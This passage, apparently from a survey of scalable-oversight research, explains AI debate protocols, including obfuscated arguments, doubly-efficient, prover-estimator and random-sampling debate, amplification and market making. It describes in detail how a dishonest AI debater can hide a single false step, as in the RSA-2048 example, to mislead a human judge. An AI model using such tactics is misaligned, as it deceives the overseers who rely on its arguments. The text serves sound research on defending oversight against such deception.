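Sampling limits the damage from the expert's errors, because the prover doesn't choose which clause the expert reads. An expert who is wrong about 20 clauses in 1,000 shifts the prover's best report by at most two percentage points. The scheme that pays a dollar for naming a bad clause has no such limit. If the expert would wrongly reject a single clause of a flawless contract, the prover earns the most by naming that clause.

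## What happens when the debaters' own computing power is limited?

Irving and colleagues' proof that debate can settle every question in PSPACE assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They removed other limits to study whether a weak judge limits what people can train strong systems to do. The assumption matters in their debate about the number of primes below 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where the opponent has to say which half of the range has the false count. To do that reliably, it has to count the primes itself. For *n* = 100, the best known method takes roughly 2<sup>50</sup> steps, or about a quadrillion. For *n* = 200, it takes about a quadrillion times as many.

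No real system has unlimited computing power, and this limit may hurt an honest debater more than a dishonest one. A dishonest debater can instantly make up a false count, while its opponent might need years to find the error.

### Debates between people

*Writeup* describes experiments that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people playing the debaters. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

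The first judges were online workers who rushed the task. The team then tried smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still did not work reliably. *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes a later screening test. To pass, judges had to answer all five reasoning questions correctly but get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would be hard for them.

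At first the dishonest debaters won by pretending not to understand questions, or by changing what they meant by "the iceberg" from one message to the next. The team responded with stricter rules. In each round, both debaters made a few short claims and objected to each other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge ruled only on the last and narrowest dispute. The team used cross-examination, described earlier, to counter shifting definitions.

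The team also had to change how debaters won. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, then in 98 cases out of 100 a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who truthfully says 98%. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced winning and losing with a proper scoring rule, the same tool that makes rational proofs work.

One kind of argument remained after all these changes. Beth Barnes was playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She knew that without friction the two jets had to travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one jet would travel further. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but could not say which step contained the error.

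### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. They reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build one for every physics question they had been studying, and they gave a general method for doing so.

Suppose the contract does not let the client cancel after a late delivery, and both debaters know this from seeing thousands of similar contracts. To argue that the client can cancel, the dishonest debater picks a related point that neither side can settle, such as whether a court would take "completion" to mean handover. It then claims that a court would read the word that way, and that if so, the client can cancel. At least one of these two claims must be false, but neither debater knows which.

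The dishonest debater can then split each claim again in the same way. Barnes and Christiano worked out a version in formal logic in which exactly one claim is false however many times the debater does this. Ten layers of splitting produce 1,024 claims, 1,023 of them true. This is like the contract with one bad clause, except that the debaters cannot recognise the false claim by reading it.

The clearest example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, which nobody has published. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. A dishonest debater could still defend the claim that it is prime:

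1. It splits the possible divisors, up to the square root of the number, into two ranges and says that neither range contains a divisor. It chooses the ranges so that each is equally likely to contain the smaller prime.
2. The opponent knows that one of the two claims is false. It has to choose one to dispute, and can only guess.
3. The dishonest debater splits the disputed range in two, and they repeat this about a thousand times, until only one number is left.
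4. The judge tries dividing by that number, finds that it does not go in exactly, and rules for the dishonest debater.

An opponent that could pick the right range every time would have factored RSA-2048.

The honest debater could instead present the quick test, with a proof that the test works. But the dishonest debater can reply that this proof has a mistake somewhere and claim to be unable to find it. The judge then has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it has a flaw but cannot point to one. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one. The dishonest debater wins if the judge accepts any argument that nobody has refuted, but if the judge rejects long arguments whenever the opponent says there must be a flaw, honest ones lose too.

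Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example itself would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof should be easy to find, while a factor of RSA-2048 is not, so failing to find a factor means little. They saw no obvious difference of this kind in the physics debates. However, they report no win rates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

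Barnes and Christiano also argue, more pessimistically, that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, instead of PSPACE or NEXP, and a single prover could establish those by sending one written argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to give the answer that unlimited computing power would give.

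### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, a way to avoid obfuscated arguments. They begin with a fixed computation of *T* steps, some of which are questions for the human oracle. The computation can be a set of instructions in ordinary language. For the contract, these might be to go through the clauses in order, look up any defined terms, ask whether each clause is sound, and answer "yes" if all of them are.

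Only the verifier's questions to the actual expert count towards the human cost. The debaters can consult the oracle as often as they like.

The debater arguing for the correct answer must be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Rational arguments instead limit the computing power of the cheating prover. The verifier must do far less work than the computation would take, and ideally the number of questions to the expert does not grow with *T*.

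If the expert always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol has three steps:

1. The first debater writes out the full *transcript* of the computation, including every question to the expert and the answer it predicts.
2. The opponent points to one step that it says is wrong, and to the earlier entries that this step depends on.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and carries out that one step, asking the expert if the step is a question. If the step is right, the first debater wins, and if not, the opponent wins.

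If the answer is "yes", an honest first debater writes the true transcript, and the opponent has no wrong step to point to. If the answer is "no", any transcript that ends in "yes" contains a step that does not follow from the ones before it. An honest opponent finds that step by running the computation and checking each step of the transcript.

In the contract example, the first debater writes a verdict on each of the 1,000 clauses, the opponent checks them all, and the expert reads at most one clause. A stronger dishonest debater would have no advantage, because the honest one only has to do the job once and can recognise any error. A dishonest debater also could not claim that a huge range contains no divisor of RSA-2048, because it would have to write out a check of every number in the range, and the agreed computation does not allow that many steps.

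In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same method with all-powerful debaters to count the bits a judge must read. The 2023 paper also has a version for judges who read everything. It repeatedly halves the computation, as in the 2018 proof, but the computation now has a feasible number of steps.

The table gives the resources required, leaving out constant factors. *S* is the memory the computation uses, and *l* is the length of a question to the expert. *K* measures how sensitive the result is to the expert's answers, as explained below.

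| Protocol | Honest debater's work | Verifier's work | Questions to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | 1 |
| Full transcript | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | 1 |
| Full transcript, uncertain answers | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

This protocol answers Chen and colleagues' objection about equal ability, because the honest debater can beat a much stronger one. But the honest debater must be able to carry out the whole computation and correctly predict every answer the expert would give. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do. They propose to keep running the debate after training, without people, and to trust the first model's answer unless the second objects.

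### When the expert's answers vary

Experts disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so a more realistic oracle answers "sound" with some probability. This gives debaters a new way to cheat. If each clause has a 97% chance of passing, a debater could write "sound" for every clause. Each entry would look plausible, but the chance of 1,000 passes in a row is less than one in ten trillion. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem in 2018 and left it open.

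Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve it by not letting either debater choose the outcomes. At each step:

1. The first debater states the probability of a "yes", say 97%.
2. Each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is.
3. If the result is at most 0.97, they record a "yes", and otherwise a "no".
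4. The opponent can stop the debate if it thinks the stated probability is wrong.

If the opponent stops the debate, the verifier asks people the disputed question many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with the stated probability. Otherwise, the last recorded result decides the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The first debater leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, the first debater wins when close to 75% of the raters see the flaw.

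The verifier cannot measure a probability exactly, so small errors will go undetected. Over *T* steps, errors of size 1/*T* could add up and reverse the result. The protocol therefore requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if each of the oracle's probabilities changes by at most δ, the probability that the computation ends in "yes" changes by less than *K*δ.

For the claim that at least half of the clauses are sound, when each has a 97% chance of passing, *K* is just under 2. For the claim that every clause is sound, when the expert would certainly pass each one, *K* is about 1,000, because lowering each probability by a hundredth of a percentage point lowers the chance that they all pass from 100% to just over 90%. The number of questions people must answer grows with *K*², so the protocol saves human effort only when *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*. It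 works well for claims that a few wrong answers would not overturn, much like the robust computations that a single prover can handle.

Under this condition, a true claim passes at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%, and repeating the debate widens the gap. The number of questions does not grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be large. With *K* = 2, the paper's formula requires about 80 million answers to the disputed question. A more careful proof could probably greatly reduce that number.

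Lean has checked the proof of this theorem. The code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, uses slightly different constants from the paper, which advises readers to trust the code's constants over its own. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The check confirms that the result follows from the definitions, but does not show whether people behave like the oracle in those definitions.

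### The price, and a second oracle

The debaters must be able to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how demanding this is with an AI system that writes software. The system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The paper proposes a protocol that avoids this requirement.

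The 2023 model can't be used to estimate how heavy this burden might be, because the debaters and the expert share one oracle. The debaters can do more steps than the expert, but the expert can judge any single step. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle to represent the intuition that a model picks up in training. Either oracle can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The debaters' oracle gives every "yes" or "no" answer that the human oracle gives, and more. A procedure can break each of its answers into a longer series of steps that a person can judge.

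Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that such a breakdown should always exist. Human judgement and AI models are both forms of computation, and computer scientists generally believe that any form of computation can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can be too large to be practical. For example, a model might use a rule of thumb that it learned from its whole training data, and the justification for that rule might be about as long as the data.

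Suppose a debater can tell immediately whether a clause is sound, but needs 1,000 steps to justify each verdict to the expert. Justifying its verdicts on 1,000 clauses would take a million steps. If the debater writes only the verdicts and then justifies the one its opponent disputes, it needs 2,000 steps.

This shortcut works if the debaters' oracle knows every answer. It does no harm if the expert doesn't know an answer, because the debaters can break the question down further. But obfuscation becomes possible when the debaters don't know either. A dishonest debater can answer 1,000 questions whose answers neither side knows, getting exactly one wrong. The opponent then needs every answer justified, which takes a million steps again. Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting the opponent test the first debater on similar questions with planted answers, but found problems for which planting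 an answer is too hard.

### A prover that sends only a number

The paid prover in Azar and Micali's counting protocol only has to find the answer, and it presents no steps in which it could hide a flaw. It can also use knowledge it couldn't explain, such as a sense from long experience that 97% of the clauses are sound. In a doubly-efficient debate, it would have to support that figure with steps the expert could check.

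However, the paid prover still has to be able to find the answer. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2<sup>100</sup>, and no system can carry out the quadrillion steps of an exact count. Barnes and colleagues consider a debate between systems that can count small ranges exactly but only estimate large ones. Even if both know the true total, a dishonest debater can add eight to it and spread the error plausibly over smaller and smaller ranges. The opponent has to guess which half to dispute each time. After ten halvings, it has less than a 1% chance of still being in a range with an error, so the false count will almost certainly win.

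A paid prover in the same position would do best to report its estimate. A standard formula gives the number of primes to about twelve digits in a fraction of a second. Under Brier's rule, the remaining error costs the prover less than 10<sup>−28</sup> dollars on average, so it has no reason to attempt the exact count. The verifier gets a very accurate number but cannot tell that it is an estimate.

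## Can debate settle arguments too long to write out?

A prover paid under Brier's rule can report an estimate without explaining it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol that lets the opponent in a debate do the same. The *prover* splits a claim into parts, and the opponent, called the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. As in the debates of 2018, the two sides follow a single path down through the argument, so nobody writes out the whole thing, and a person judges the claim at the end.

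1. The prover answers the question, yes or no. The estimator states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims, with a rule that turns their answers into an answer for the claim.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, which can depend on how the earlier subclaims turn out.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
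5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4. After *d* splits, a person judges the last subclaim.

### Betting against the estimator

The game is zero-sum, and the largest payment comes at the end. Let *p* be the estimator's probability for the last subclaim, and let the result be 1 if the person judges it true and 0 if not. A prover that said "too low" receives the result minus *p*, in dollars. One that said "too high" receives *p* minus the result, and one that said "about right" receives nothing.

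Disputes higher up work the same way, but without a person. A program draws answers to the subclaims at random, using the estimator's own probabilities, and applies the prover's rule to them. This tests whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims are consistent with its probability for the whole claim. A dispute about a claim *k* splits away from the person's judgement pays only 1/*ρ*<sup>*k*</sup> as much as one the person judges, where *ρ* is a number fixed in advance. There is also an opening payment, which averages 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> dollars times the probability the estimator gave the prover's answer.

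The estimator is like a bookmaker who quotes a price *p* for a ticket that pays a dollar if a subclaim is true, then lets the prover buy or sell at that price. This payoff alone is not a proper scoring rule, because if the prover always bought, the estimator would do best to quote a full dollar, whatever it believed. It becomes something like a scoring rule because the prover chooses its side after seeing the price. If the subclaim is true with probability *s* and the prover knows this, the prover earns the difference between *s* and *p* on average, so the estimator loses least by quoting *s*. An error of a tenth of a percentage point costs the estimator a tenth of a cent at the last step, 500 times as much as under Brier's rule.

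A prover that doesn't know *s* has no such advantage, so the estimator can give a wrong probability and lose nothing on average. This is how the protocol deals with obfuscated arguments.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the client can cancel the contract after a late delivery, and supports this with ten subclaims that must all be true. Both sides know the conclusion is false, so at least one subclaim must be false. Suppose exactly one is, and neither side can tell which. In the older debates, the opponent had to choose one subclaim to attack and would pick a true one nine times in ten. The estimator can instead give the whole claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%.

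If the prover bets that 90% is too low, it gains ten cents nine times in ten and loses 90 cents the tenth time, which averages to zero. So does the opposite bet. The opening payment is also zero, because the estimator gave the prover's answer no chance of being right. The prover would have earned more by admitting that the client can't cancel.

The estimator's probabilities still have to be consistent. If it treated the ten subclaims as independent, they would all come out true in 35% of the random draws, which contradicts a probability of zero for the whole. So it assigns 90% to the first subclaim, eight-ninths to the second if the first came out true, and so on, down to zero for the last if the other nine were true. Once a subclaim comes out false, it assigns 100% to all the remaining ones. Every draw then has exactly one false subclaim. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can give each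 half of the disputed range an even chance.

### An error in the theorem, and a new definition of stability

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and no flaws. The prover says so and lists every clause as a subclaim. The estimator gives the whole claim a probability of 0% and each clause 99.9%, which is consistent if exactly one clause is bad. Whichever clause the prover picks, the estimate is off by a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover wins only a tenth of a cent. With *ρ* = 4 and a single split, an honest estimator would have had to pay the prover 6.25 cents at the opening, so the estimator does better by lying.

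To rule this out, the honest prover's argument has to be *stable*, meaning small errors about the parts cannot add up to a large error about the whole. The 2025 version of the paper describing the protocol had an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 correction fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

The old definition allowed each of the estimator's probabilities, given the answers before it, to shift by a small amount, and required the final result to shift by even less. A majority vote among many subclaims can pass this test, because small errors that are nearly independent seldom overturn a majority. But an estimator can make its errors coincide by assigning a 1% chance to all the subclaims being false together. Each subclaim's overall probability is then off by one percentage point, and so is the result of the vote. The old definition did not count this as a small shift,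 because after the first subclaim comes out false, the estimator's probabilities for all the others are completely wrong.

The new definition uses only the overall probability of each subclaim. A split is *ρ*-stable if errors of at most ε in those probabilities can shift the result by at most *ρ*ε, however the errors are arranged. No useful split has a *ρ* below 1, because the errors can always coincide. If the conclusion requires all *q* subclaims to be true, *ρ* is *q*.

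Bets pay *ρ* times as much at each level down, to offset how much an error can shrink. Suppose the estimator's probability for a true claim is too low by *e*. If its figures for the parts don't fit that probability, the prover bets "too low" and wins the difference. If they do fit, stability implies that at least one part is off by *e*/*ρ* or more. The prover picks the part with the largest error, where the higher payment gives it just as much to win. At the last level, a person's judgement settles the bet. In total the prover wins at least *e*/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> from the lie, which had reduced its opening payment by only *e*/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>.

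### What the corrected theorem promises

This reasoning establishes the protocol's version of completeness. An honest prover that can give a stable argument and answer every subclaim in it earns at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> dollars on average, however much computing power the estimator has. With *ρ* = 4 and three splits, the guaranteed average is 1/256 of a dollar, or about 0.39 cents.

Soundness doesn't depend on stability. For any strategy the prover might follow, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most

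(share of questions it answers correctly)/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*,

where *η* is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. In the same example, a prover that lies on one question in ten earns at most 0.35 cents plus *η*, so *η* has to be well below 0.04 cents for honesty to pay better. Brown-Cohen and Irving conclude that stability is needed for the method to be useful, but not for it to be safe. If a question has no stable argument, an honest prover may go unrewarded, but a dishonest one still gains nothing from its lies.

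The theorem allows the estimator to call on the prover's own strategy as often as it likes, and counts the steps it needs on top of that. Leaving out constants, the number is

*q* 2<sup>3*q*</sup> *n* *d*²/*η*²,

where *n* is the length of the question. For a fixed number of subclaims per split, this is polynomial, and in that sense the two sides need comparable computing power. But the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> is already about a billion for ten subclaims, and about 10<sup>89</sup> for 99. It appears because the estimator has to keep track of every combination of answers, and ten subclaims have 1,024 of them.

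Nobody has a practical way to find such an estimator either. The proof starts with one that treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. It then looks for any way this prover could tell the estimates from the truth, adjusts the estimates to remove it, and repeats. The number of adjustments is limited, so the finished estimator is not too large. However, each adjustment uses the correct answers, which would take exponential time to compute. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find one. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes both the exponential-time step, which the institute suspects is unavoidable, and the estimator's need for more computing power than the prover.

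The soundness guarantee holds on average over many questions, and could hardly hold for each one. If the estimator gives a true subclaim a 90% probability, a prover that happens to bet that this is too low wins ten cents. The prover's gains and losses from such bets cancel only over many questions. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that a judge will detect a particular lie, only that a prover that lies often will earn less than one that seldom does.

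The guarantee also depends on who moves first. The estimator only has to choose probabilities that fool one particular prover, and a prover with a new way of spotting errors might beat it. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to a strategy, the other gives its best reply, and the first could not have done better by committing to a different strategy. Here the prover commits first. In any such equilibrium, even an approximate one, the prover answers all but a small share of questions correctly, provided that it knows the answers and has stable arguments for nearly all of them. To get close to this in training, the paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against an estimator that has adapted to it. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, describes a first attempt to train language models to play the game.

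### Does this answer the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Beth Barnes, who had first run into the problem, replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that she was impressed by the technical work. But she did not think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts, and she found the paper's title a little misleading.

Barnes's main point was that prover-estimator debate does not solve the examples in her original post. She had never doubted that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but honest arguments would then lose too. The protocol removes the reward for obfuscation, but it is only guaranteed to reward honest arguments that are stable. A mathematical proof is not stable, because every step has to be right, and neither is any other chain of reasoning in which errors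 accumulate. Barnes hoped instead for a protocol that could identify when the debaters would quickly find any flaw, and accept a long, fragile argument in that case.

She was writing about the 2025 definition, which did not count such arguments as stable at all. The corrected definition counts them as stable, but with a *ρ* as large as the number of parts, so the honest prover's reward becomes tiny.

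Irving agreed, adding that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect the problem. He hoped to see more debates between people and better collections of test questions. The post does not establish whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, thought many people would still have reason to change their minds, because they may not have realised that obfuscation threatened only honest arguments, not the judge's ability to resist dishonest ones.

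Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest making arguments stable by collecting independent evidence. If many separate pieces of evidence support a claim, a mistake about one of them changes little. But someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent. Five court rulings on the meaning of "completion" are much weaker support if four of them merely followed the first. UK AISI treats this as a separate research problem, and warns that people's biases are correlated across judges and over time. It also expects most real arguments to have at least one fragile point, such as the step where the prover spells out what a vague question means. The theorem assumes that everyone already agrees on those points.

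Another commenter asked what would happen if the prover knew where the flaw was and the estimator didn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have access to the same knowledge, as two copies of one model would. A stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator had no defence against. This assumption brings back the requirement of equal ability that doubly-efficient debate had removed.

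### Picking a part at random

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a protocol that removed the estimates. The opponent can either show that the prover's argument is too fragile or pick one part at random and ask the prover to defend that part. Brown-Cohen is one of the paper's four authors.

They give the example of an AI system that has done some social science research and has to defend a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and the prover says that 66 of them meet this test. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most 49 do, so the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent that picks one of the 66 at random, without having read any of them, has a slightly better than one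 in four chance of picking one the prover is wrong about.

If the prover says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false entry would overturn the majority. Checking one of those 50 at random would find it one time in 50. Under the protocol, the prover immediately loses the debate for making an argument this fragile. Li and colleagues defend this rule on the grounds that human judgements are fallible, which is also why Chen and colleagues required robustness.

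To apply the rule to arguments of any shape, they use a measure called *fractional block sensitivity*. It starts from the answers that the prover has given to the subclaims:

- A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all of them were reversed, would reverse the conclusion.
- Give every subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1.
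- The fractional block sensitivity, *ρ*, is the smallest total weight that makes this possible.

For the 66 papers, every set of 17 is a sensitive block, so a weight of 1/17 on each paper is enough. The total is 66/17, about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. For the 50 papers, each one is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so *ρ* is 50.

The opponent also uses the weights to choose a subclaim, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If the prover's conclusion is false, the subclaims the prover answered falsely form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of *ρ*, so the opponent picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

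This *ρ* is the same number as in the corrected definition of stability. The best chance of hitting a lie that a random check can guarantee is 1/*ρ*. The smallest error per subclaim with which a dishonest estimator can hide a completely false conclusion is also 1/*ρ*. The two are equal because of duality, a standard result about optimisation problems of this kind.

The measure predates its use in debate. Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit it to Tal and, independently, to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. Up to a constant factor, it equals the number of places a randomized checker must look to test an untrusted proof, a quantity Aaronson had introduced earlier. It also covers the robust computations for which Chen and colleagues built single-prover protocols, since *ρ* is at most 1/ε if the result stays the same when a share ε of the answers changes.

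### The cost of each further level

The full protocol repeats this step:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and answers each of them. If the answers don't lead to its claim by a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, it loses.
2. The opponent works out *ρ* for this split. If it is above an agreed limit, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using the weights, and the prover has to defend its answer to that one.
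4. After *d* splits, a person judges the last subclaim. The prover wins if the person agrees with its answer.

Each time a prover splits a false claim, there is at least a 1/*ρ* chance that it must defend another false claim next. The opponent therefore wins with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> after *d* splits. With 99 subclaims per split, three splits and a limit of 4, the opponent has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of winning, and the whole argument has 970,299 (99³) subclaims at the bottom. With five splits, the chance would be at least about 1 in 1,000, and there would be about 9.5 billion subclaims at the bottom.

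A single debate has only a one in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, but an honest prover with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim after a single loss. About 300 debates would expose a false claim 99% of the time. A person would have to judge 300 subclaims, and the prover would have to answer at most 89,100, less than a tenth of the number at the bottom of the argument. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement here, but the debaters would have to write out and check all 970,299 steps.

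The new guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, it holds for each question separately, because the random pick catches any false claim with at least the stated probability. Second, neither side has to adapt to the other. An honest prover wins against every possible opponent, and the opponent's sampling works against every possible prover, even one that knows where its own argument is false. Li and colleagues call honesty a *dominant strategy* for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the other does. An opponent that knew which subclaim was false could win more often by picking it, but the guarantee doesn't rely on this. They expect training to be more stable and manageable for games of this kind than for games with only a Stackelberg equilibrium.

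The opponent only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not whether any of them is true. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, an ordinary program could act as the opponent, and the debate would then be an exchange between one prover and a verifier that tosses coins. The prover still has to find a stable argument and answer every subclaim in it correctly.

People's blind spots also remain a problem in both protocols. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the 2025 post, pointed out that the prover writes the subclaims, so it can phrase them in ways that people tend to misjudge. Irving agreed that this is a serious issue. In the newer protocol the prover no longer chooses which subclaim the person sees, but it still writes all of them.

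### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle can avoid this dependence on *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. Suppose every split in an argument has a *ρ* of at least a certain size, and the questions at the bottom are all different. They treat the judge and an honest opponent as a single checker, show it the entire argument and let it talk to the prover without limit. If the checker asks the oracle *m* questions, there is some false case in which its chance of accepting differs from its chance in the true case by at most *m*/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>.

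The proof uses the fact that many different sets of answers at the bottom would each overturn the conclusion if they were reversed. If a checker asks only *m* questions, there must be at least one such set that it asks about with a probability of at most *m*/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. If exactly those answers are false, the checker will usually see what it would have seen if the claim were true, and give the same verdict. The exponent comes from how nested arguments combine. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) had shown in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* that a closely related measure at most multiplies when one function sits inside another, and that it multiplies exactly under fairly general conditions.

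For the argument with *ρ* = 4 and three splits, a checker must ask at least 52 questions to be right 90% of the time in both cases. This bound also counts the many questions the opponent asks the oracle, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the expert answers one question.

In the contract example, *ρ* depends heavily on the claim. For claims of the form "at least this many clauses are sound", *ρ* is the number of clauses the prover calls sound, divided by the smallest number it must be wrong about if the claim is false.

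| Claim about the 1,000 clauses | Clauses the prover calls sound | Fewest it must be wrong about if the claim is false | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 500 are sound | 970 | 471 | 2.1 |
| At least 950 are sound | 970 | 21 | 46 |
| All are sound | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

If the limit is 4, a prover that truthfully says every clause is sound loses immediately. If the limit is 1,000, the opponent picks a clause at random and finds a single bad one once in a thousand debates, which is no better than the expert reading a random clause alone. The lower bound shows that, whatever the method, the checker still needs 667 readings to catch a single bad clause two times in three, the same number as an expert working alone.

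Splitting the contract differently doesn't help. If the prover divided it into ten parts, each part into ten sections and each section into ten clauses, *ρ* would be 10 at each level but still 10³, or 1,000, overall. More evidence doesn't help either. If five independent opinions supported each clause and the majority decided, *ρ* would be 5/3 for one clause and about 1,667 for the whole contract. The extra opinions protect against an expert's occasional mistake, but they don't make a single bad clause easier to find.

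For a contract of this length, doubly-efficient debate is the better choice, because an opponent can easily read 1,000 clauses. A claim that nothing is wrong anywhere, such as that a very large program has no security flaw, becomes a problem when the argument is too long for anyone to read through. Li and colleagues suggest two ways a future protocol might get past their bound. It could use the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the prover, which their own protocol ignores. Or it could assume more about human judgement than that people answer questions, though they think it implausible that anyone could use the internal structure of human judgement the way Shamir's proof uses the structure of a formula.

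## What do other oversight methods assume about the stronger system?

Rational proofs and debate work even if the stronger system doesn't aim to be truthful, as long as it tries to earn the payment or win the debate. Other oversight methods use different rewards and make different assumptions. Amplification and recursive reward modelling rely on models that already answer smaller questions honestly. Market making rewards a model for predicting what a person will come to believe. Some other methods train a model to satisfy a checker, so the result is only as reliable as the checker.

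### Helpers that are already trustworthy

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed *amplification* in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the model being trained, and combines the replies into an answer. The model learns to give that answer in one step, and the improved model then helps with harder questions.

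For the contract, the expert would start by judging single clauses while the model learns to predict the verdicts. To judge a section of ten clauses, the expert would ask ten copies of the model about one clause each. The expert would then judge a part of 100 clauses by asking about its ten sections, and the whole contract by asking about its ten parts, so the expert never handles more than ten replies at once.

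The model is rewarded at every level for matching the expert's combined answer, and no opponent gains by exposing a mistake. If the copy responsible for clauses 601 to 700 wrongly reports that they are all sound, the expert passes this on, and the model learns to repeat it. The method therefore works only if the copies are right at each level before the next level begins. Small error rates can also add up. If the model wrongly rejects one sound clause in a thousand, at random, it will reject at least one clause in 63% of flawless contracts of this length.

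The questions also have to get smaller. Suppose clauses 40 and 612 are each sound only if the other is. A copy asked about either clause then asks another copy about the other. Calling both sound is consistent, and so is calling both bad, so training could settle on either answer. Christiano and co-authors avoided this difficulty in their experiments, which used a short program in place of the person and simple algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network.

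Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling* in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A *reward model* learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate new work, and its predictions serve as the reward for training another system. When the work is too hard for people to rate alone, they get help from models trained in the same way on narrower tasks. One helper might trace the contract's defined terms and another summarise the relevant court rulings. Training rewards the drafting model for whatever the expert, with this help, is likely to approve.

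This method assumes that judging work is easier than producing it, and that the helpers are honest. If a helper left out the one ruling against clause 612, the expert would approve the clause, and the drafting model would learn to write more clauses like it.

Neither method guarantees anything if the helpers are unreliable. If every helper is right and every question can be split into smaller ones, amplification always gives the right answer and can in theory solve any problem in PSPACE, as debate can. But this assumes that the model's answers can be trusted, which is what the expert wanted to find out.

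### Paying a model to predict what a person will believe

Of these methods, *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) comes closest to a rational proof. It trains two models, a predictor and an adversary, on yes-or-no questions:

1. The predictor states the probability that a person will give to "yes" at the end of the procedure.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to move the predictor's next estimate as far as possible, in either direction.
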